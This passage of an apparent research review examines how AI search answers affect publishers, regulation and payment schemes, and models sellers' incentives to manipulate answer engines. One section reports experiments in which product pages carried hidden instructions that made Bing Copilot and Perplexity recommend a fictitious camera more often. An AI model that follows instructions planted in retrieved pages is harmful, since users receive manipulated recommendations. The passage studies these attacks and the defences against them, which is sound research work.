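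Better evidence about traffic may not be enough in an American court, because an antitrust plaintiff has to show more than a loss of visits. Penske Media, a magazine publisher, sued Google that same month, arguing that Google coerces publishers into supplying content for AI answers that reduce their traffic. Mehta has since dismissed Penske's antitrust claims and those of the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to Abu-Fadel. In an article on the policy implications, Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that their experiment does not define a market, examine whether Google excluded competitors or establish a violation. They think the experiment might matter more in copyright cases, where courts consider whether a new use replaces the original.

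Britain has gone furthest in giving publishers control. Its Competition and Markets Authority's rules let a publisher keep its content out of Overviews without disappearing from ordinary results. Stronach reports in *Study*, an article for MediaCat UK, that Google will test the controls in Britain before introducing them worldwide. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, objects that the rules give publishers no way to earn money from AI use and do not set out how the regulator would enforce them against Google.

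Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will bring visits back, because Google can still write an Overview from other publishers' pages. Radsch, who directs a media policy centre at the Open Markets Institute, agrees that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little.

The experiment's numbers allow a more precise answer. Take a page that ranks first and that the Overview cites. It receives about 12 clicks per 100 searches from its rank, plus c from the citation, where c is at most 1. If its publisher opts out, and p is the chance that Google then shows no Overview, the page can expect 12 + 11p clicks. Opting out therefore increases visits if

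11p > c

With c = 1, this requires p to be above 9%. It may well be that high for a local newspaper that is the only source for a story, but it will not be for one of fifty sites with the same recipe, since Google can use the other forty-nine. The calculation assumes that opting out does not affect the page's ordinary rank. Agarwal and Sen warn that it might, if appearing in Overviews and ranking well reinforce each other over time. The calculation also ignores the value of a mention, which matters more to a manufacturer than to the newspaper.

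Opting out can benefit a publisher but make the answers worse. If the magazines that test antivirus programs opt out and the manufacturers do not, an Overview about antivirus programs will rely more on the manufacturers' own claims. The opt-out control protects honest publishers but may leave more room for planted pages, unless Google shows fewer Overviews when good sources are missing.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on December 9, 2025. The Commission is examining whether Google used content from publishers and YouTube for AI without paying them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse, PPC Land reports. Three groups, including the Movement for an Open Web, had complained to the Commission and the British authority in June. Radsch lists competition authorities in Brazil and India among those still examining Google's AI search, and urges them all to use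 the new experiment. None of these inquiries had produced a decision on the evidence when Radsch wrote in late November 2026.

Google has begun to pay some publishers. According to Abu-Fadel, Google says that about 400 publishers, including The Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, take part in a pilot programme for licensing news to its AI products. The Information and Digiday have reported a separate test of payments for content in Overviews and AI Mode, but its terms are not public.

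The experiment allows a rough estimate of what Google would have to pay publishers to replace lost advertising income. A page in first place loses about 110 visits for every 1,000 Overviews. At $9 to $31 per thousand page views, that comes to between $1 and $3.40 per 1,000 Overviews. This would not replace the subscriptions, reader data and reading habits that visits also bring, so Agarwal and Sen prefer more prominent links, perhaps combined with payment. Google has made some links more prominent since the experiment, but nobody has published a comparable test of the new design.

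Who gets paid matters as much as the price. Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers because they have more bargaining power. Small sites have already lost the most search traffic. Paying for every citation would include them, but it would also pay anyone who planted a page that an AI Overview cited. Google would therefore need to verify publishers before paying them, which could again exclude honest but little-known sites.

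## Incentives of creators and platforms: models and market evidence

Sellers have a reason to plant pages even if nobody pays for citations, and each must also consider what its rivals will do. An antivirus maker that would prefer an honest market may still plant false reviews because it expects a competitor to do so. If both plant them, both can end up worse off than if neither had, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

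### Four sellers on two engines

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested for this dilemma on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published pages for fictitious products, such as cameras, and asked the engines to recommend one. Some pages contained text, mostly hidden instructions, meant to make the model favour the product. When the page for one of two similar cameras contained such text, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Against real cameras from established brands, adding such text raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%.

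The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of the sellers attacked. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many rivals also attacked. But as more sellers attacked, the engines recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when there were several attacks.

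The researchers told the engines to search a particular domain, so the sellers did not have to compete for retrieval. The attacks were also commands of a kind that almost never worked on the newer models in the SearchGEO experiments. False reviews still work, but they give an engine less reason to refuse an answer than commands do, even when all four sellers use them. It is therefore unclear whether all four sellers would still lose recommendations today.

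### How long honesty can last

Suppose two antivirus makers compete every month. This table gives one maker's net income, with invented numbers:

| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Maker stays honest | 50 | 20 |
| Maker manipulates | 70 | 40 |

Manipulating brings in 20 more than staying honest, whatever the rival does. If the two competed only once, both would manipulate and net 40 each, although each would have netted 50 if both had stayed honest.

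Repeated competition can change this, because a maker that cheats now may suffer for it later. Suppose both stay honest until one manipulates, and then both manipulate for good. Let δ be the weight a maker puts on next month's income relative to this month's. Staying honest is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking the peace is worth 70 now plus 40 in every later month. Honesty lasts if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 70 + 40δ/(1 − δ)

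which simplifies to δ ≥ 20/30, or two thirds. The cheat gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later month. At a weight of two thirds, those later losses add up to exactly 20.

The general version comes from Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. Two sellers of interchangeable products share a market worth 1. An attack costs c and works with probability p, and a seller whose attack alone succeeds takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market whose value has shrunk to β, because users trust the answers less. With the same permanent retaliation, honesty lasts if

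δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

The antivirus example is a special case with a market of 100, a success rate of 60%, a cost of 10 and no loss of trust (β = 1). When both makers attack, each pays 10 only to cancel out the other's attack. Damage to the engine's reputation gives sellers a reason not to attack. If two successful attacks halved the market's value, each maker would net 31 instead of 40, and the required weight would fall from 67% to 51%.

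Cheap attacks make honesty harder to sustain. If the two makers' market is worth $1,000 a month, an order like Liu and colleagues' $14 one costs 1.4 on the example's scale. If it worked as often as the attacks in the example, the required weight would rise to 95%. A one-time cost deters cheating even less. With a single payment of 10 and no loss of trust, the cheat would net 50 again from the second month on and lose nothing later, so honesty could never last. The sales manager CCTV interviewed said his firm had to keep publishing, which suggests the costs recur.

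Hu finds that when sellers differ, honesty depends on the seller most tempted to attack. A seller is more tempted if its attacks work more often or cost less, or if it cares less about the future. A fraudulent shop that plans to close within a month cares almost nothing about next month, so the threat of retaliation can't restrain it.

Hu also concludes that honesty becomes easier to sustain as the number of attackers grows. This result is doubtful, because the formula for many sellers assigns every attacker a winner's share even when its own attack failed. With two sellers, the shares can add up to more than the whole market. A corrected calculation for the first seller to cheat suggests that honesty becomes harder to sustain. With four sellers in the example's market, each would net 25 if all were honest and 15 if all attacked, while a lone attacker would net 60. The required weight is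 then (60 − 25)/(60 − 15), or 78%, compared with 67% for two sellers.

The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. In practice, sellers see rankings and citations, which vary from run to run even without an attack, and a rival's planted review may look like a customer's. Hu acknowledges that such noise would make honesty harder to maintain.

### When weaker attacks encourage attacking

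Hu shows that a filter that makes attacks fail more often can encourage them. Consider two sellers who share a market worth 100 a month and pay 7 per attack. They value each month at half the month before, so all later months together count as much as the current one. Two successful attacks destroy 80% of the market's value (β = 0.2). If both sellers stay honest, each gets 50 this month and the equivalent of 50 from all later months, for a total of 100.

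| Chance that an attack works | Net from attacking first | Net per month once both attack | Total value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| 60% | 73 | 28.6 | 101.6 |
| 30% | 58 | 39.4 | 97.4 |

When attacks succeed 90% of the time, the first attack is very profitable, but the conflict that follows is so damaging that both sellers prefer to stay honest. A filter that cuts the success rate to 60% makes the conflict bearable, so sellers do better by attacking. Only a much better filter, which cuts the rate to 30%, makes honesty the better choice again.

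This result depends on retaliation that never ends. If the rival retaliates only once (tit for tat), the sellers never attack in the same month and the market keeps its value. Honesty then lasts if δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p. With a constant cost, a lower success rate always makes honesty easier to sustain. But it can make honesty harder to sustain if attacks with a lower success rate are also much cheaper, for example if the cost rises with the square of the success rate.

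Hu describes a related problem, the "futile defense region", in which attackers can choose how strong an attack to launch. In the example, a 62.5% success rate is the most profitable, so sellers would attack at that rate with or without a filter that caps success at 70%. The reversal in the table therefore applies only when sellers can't choose a milder attack.

Hu recommends combining filters with measures that raise the cost of attacks and the value of a good record, such as repeated audits and reputation systems. This is sensible, but nobody has measured how much trust two competing attacks destroy or how patient sellers are, so we can't tell whether a better filter would backfire in any real market. Filters also protect users from sellers who would attack anyway.

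### Several optimizers at once

Honest optimization has a milder version of the same problem. Puerto and colleagues describe it as "a congested and a zero-sum game", in which early adopters gain an advantage that fades as others copy them. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), using the questions and five-page sets from the 2023 benchmark. They rewrote zero to four of a page's rivals with a mixture of known methods and had the open model gpt-oss-120b write the answers.

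An unedited page's share of the answer fell from 20.0% when no rival pages were optimized to an average of about 17.5% when one to four were. When all four rivals were optimized, a page rewritten with any single method, such as adding quotations, did worse than an unedited page did when no pages were optimized. Its owner would have paid for the rewrite and still been worse off, though the page would have done even worse unedited.

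Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read the rival pages and choose a combination of 15 rewriting methods. It raised a page's share to 32.6% when rivals were not optimized, and this fell by only 11.4% when all four were. However, the rivals did not respond to the rewritten page. If all five pages used the same system, most of the advantage would disappear, because the shares add up to 100%.

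The answers also changed with this system. A language model scored them lower for faithfulness (4.90, down from 8.29) but higher for covering key points (7.48, up from 6.60). Sourirajan and colleagues had forbidden invented quotations and sources. They argue that the faithfulness score also penalises true additions, but acknowledge that it can't distinguish these from fabrications. Competition for visibility may therefore lower the quality of answers even when no seller intends to deceive, but this experiment can't establish that.

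### What the platform gains and loses

These models do not include the engine's developer as a player, although its choices determine the success rate and cost of an attack. Wen and colleagues describe the developer's aim as giving a helpful answer, whereas a seller and its GEO firm want exposure. A developer needs accurate answers to keep its users, but accuracy costs money, as Zhang and colleagues showed when they estimated the cost of screening retrieved text.

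In simplified form, checking pays for the developer if

m · d · n · L > k

where m is the share of answers that are manipulated, d is the share of those that the check would correct, n is the chance that a user would have noticed the error, L is the income lost when one does, and k is the cost of checking an answer. Suppose that one answer in 100 is manipulated, the check corrects half of these, one user in ten would notice, and each of those users costs the developer 20 cents in later business. Checking is then worth a hundredth of a cent per answer. The numbers are invented, but the gap they illustrate is real: the money that a user wastes on a bad antivirus program does not enter the developer's calculation. Undisclosed payment is even harder for users to notice.

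Advertising and ownership give platforms other motives. Google's ad clicks held steady in the experiment in which publishers lost visits, so Google had little immediate financial reason to send more readers to other sites. A developer that also owns websites can keep both the reader and the advertising income by citing its own pages, and some Chinese engines cite their developers' pages disproportionately often. These motives don't necessarily lead to bad answers, but either can lead a platform to favour a source for reasons other than its reliability.

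A developer that considers long-term profit might behave differently. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that creators must put in effort to make good content. In its model, when Overviews divert their visitors, creators put in less effort, the content gets worse, and users leave. In tests on real click data, Overviews therefore reduced the search engine's long-term profit. Citing sources in the Overview or paying creators could raise that profit in a range of scenarios.

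If this is right, Google should want to support publishers without being told to. One obstacle is that better content also helps its competitors. An engine that pays for a magazine's antivirus tests improves the pages that other engines read, so the platforms face a prisoner's dilemma in which each may wait for another to pay.

### Models of investment in original work

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, studies a platform that gives too little weight to the future supply of content. It sends publishers so few visits that the open web can no longer sustain information that is expensive to produce. The model assumes truthful content, accurate answers and rational users, so manipulation would be an additional problem. The decline can also reinforce itself, because visits reveal which sources people find useful. With fewer visits, conventional search gets worse at judging sources,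 and more people turn to AI. Chan proposes royalties for the visits that publishers lose, audited records of where information came from, and extra payment for topics on which much else depends.

*Market Design for AI* (2026) finds that creators in its model make no effort if AI companies may use their work for free. Even if an AI company offers a contract, its power as the dominant buyer lets it set a price too low to support enough investment in quality. The legal regime in the model covers training rather than retrieval, and real creators have other reasons to work. Newspapers have subscribers, and volunteers write for Wikipedia without pay. The model is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the incentive than to its size.

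Creators may also change what they produce rather than how much. In the model of Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, a producer divides limited capacity between information that everyone values and information for readers with particular tastes. An antivirus magazine, for example, could test detection rates or write about features for gamers. As the AI becomes more reliable, the market passes through three phases:

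- An unreliable AI has no effect.
- A moderately reliable AI forces producers to lower their prices, but no readers leave and the content stays the same.
- A highly reliable AI attracts the readers who were least suited to each producer. The magazine then has less reason to run general tests and more reason to serve the gamers who remain.

The shift is larger when few producers compete. In an extension where the AI's reliability depends on what producers publish, producers hold back generally useful information partly to weaken the AI, and may do so before any reader has left. The model assumes that readers pay for content, that producers can charge different readers different prices, and that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. Many websites rely on advertising instead and can't respond by cutting prices, so the middle phase may not apply to them.

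Other models examine rules a platform could set. In *Strategic Content Creation with Age of GenAI* (2025), creators choose the quality of their work and how much of it to share with an AI that competes with them for visitors. The AI's quality depends on what they share, so the platform has a reason to give them some of its revenue. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) compares rules that trade user welfare against publisher welfare. It finds that rules under which publishers never settle on fixed content can benefit overall welfare.

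Cloudflare and Amazon let publishers charge AI crawlers for access, but *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) argues that the article is the wrong unit of payment because AI answers use separate facts and comments. Its proposed marketplace would value short statements instead. A fact that many publishers report would count as a single item, which would reduce the reward for copying. But a publisher could invent a laboratory result that no one else has reported, so the marketplace would have to check facts before paying for them.

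### What the market sells

According to Wen and colleagues, GEO firms such as Profound, AirOps and Goodie repeatedly put questions to live engines and report how often each brand and page appears. They then use language models to generate variations on the questions buyers might ask, along with text to match them. The firms place this text on the client's website and on outside sites that the engines tend to cite for that topic, such as Reddit, and measure again.

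Investors have put millions of dollars into such firms, which shows that they expect demand but not that the service works. A firm that sells both measurements and fixes has an incentive to find problems and then improvements. Because citations normally change over time, it will find some of both even if its service has no effect.

Websites filled with low-quality AI-written text are also multiplying quickly. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report data on these sites from DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement firm. Requests for advertisements on their pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, or about 21% a month. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier but only four times the traffic, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth.

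An ad request is a page's call for an advertisement, whether or not an advertiser pays or a person sees the ad. Some of the growth could reflect better detection. The figures still show that mass-produced text is spreading while established publishers lose search traffic, presumably because the text costs so little to produce that a few visits can pay for it. They do not show how often answer engines cite these sites or how many of the pages contain false claims.

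### The feared loop, link by link

Many of these concerns combine into a prediction that AI answers will reduce visits, publishers will do less original work, more topics will become data voids, and manipulation will get easier. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes an extreme version in which creators stop producing and the AI systems that depend on them run out of new content, but presents it as an extrapolation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan likewise call the feedback between lost traffic and lost content "potential".

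Researchers have measured the fall in visits, but the evidence that it reduces original work is mixed. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared newspapers' websites with retailers' websites. Newspapers did not publish more text after ChatGPT appeared. Relative to retailers' pages, however, interactive elements on their pages grew by 68.1%, and advertising and targeting technology grew by 50.1%. Editorial and content jobs also made up a larger share of newspapers' job advertisements.

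These results are evidence against an immediate collapse of journalism, but they test the loop only weakly. The main newspaper sample has only 30 sites, and the content analysis mostly ends in May 2024, when Google introduced Overviews in the United States. Job advertisements and the amount of advertising technology on a page also don't measure how many investigations are finished or how good the reporting is. Zhao and Berman found that large publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks, so withholding content did not protect them.

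Some later cases do connect lost traffic to cuts. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. Business Insider's decline is measured from before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of it. Ziff Davis, by contrast, lost far less revenue than search traffic, which gives a large publisher some room to keep its staff.

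Online communities have responded differently. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, cite research that found a 25% fall in questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Their own study of Reddit found growth. Google's Overviews can cite general-audience communities but not sexually explicit ones, so the researchers compared the two groups across 105,012 communities. After Overviews expanded internationally in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0%, and the number of people commenting by 12.4%, relative to the explicit ones.

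The gains were more than twice as large in communities about personal experience as in those about facts. Zhang, Cui and Zhang suggest that a summary can give readers a fact directly but can only draw their attention to a discussion. After Google launched the conversational AI Mode, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. The researchers found no clear effect on new posts, so there is no evidence here that people started more discussions. The comparison also assumes that both kinds of community would otherwise have followed the same trend. Comment counts include planted comments, which companies have more reason to write where answer engines can cite them.

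No study cited here has measured whether data voids are becoming more common as a result. A newspaper that lays off reporters might drop stories that other outlets also cover, which would leave no void, or it might drop the only local coverage of a subject. Sellers and content farms may also fill the gap, so that a search returns plenty of pages but no independent evidence. A researcher could test this by counting, every year, how many independently researched pages address each question on a fixed list.

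The live experiments support the link between voids and manipulation, but they used invented voids. Nobody has shown that a topic becomes easier to manipulate when publishers abandon it, and their old articles might keep offering some protection for years.

The chain would become a loop only if manipulation also further reduced visits to honest publishers. Losing citations to manipulated pages would cause little of that reduction, because a citation in an Overview brings so few visits. Chan's model describes a more plausible route, in which poorer information about sources weakens conventional search and pushes more people towards AI answers, but this result remains theoretical. Manipulation could even weaken the loop if enough users noticed bad answers and went back to opening pages themselves.
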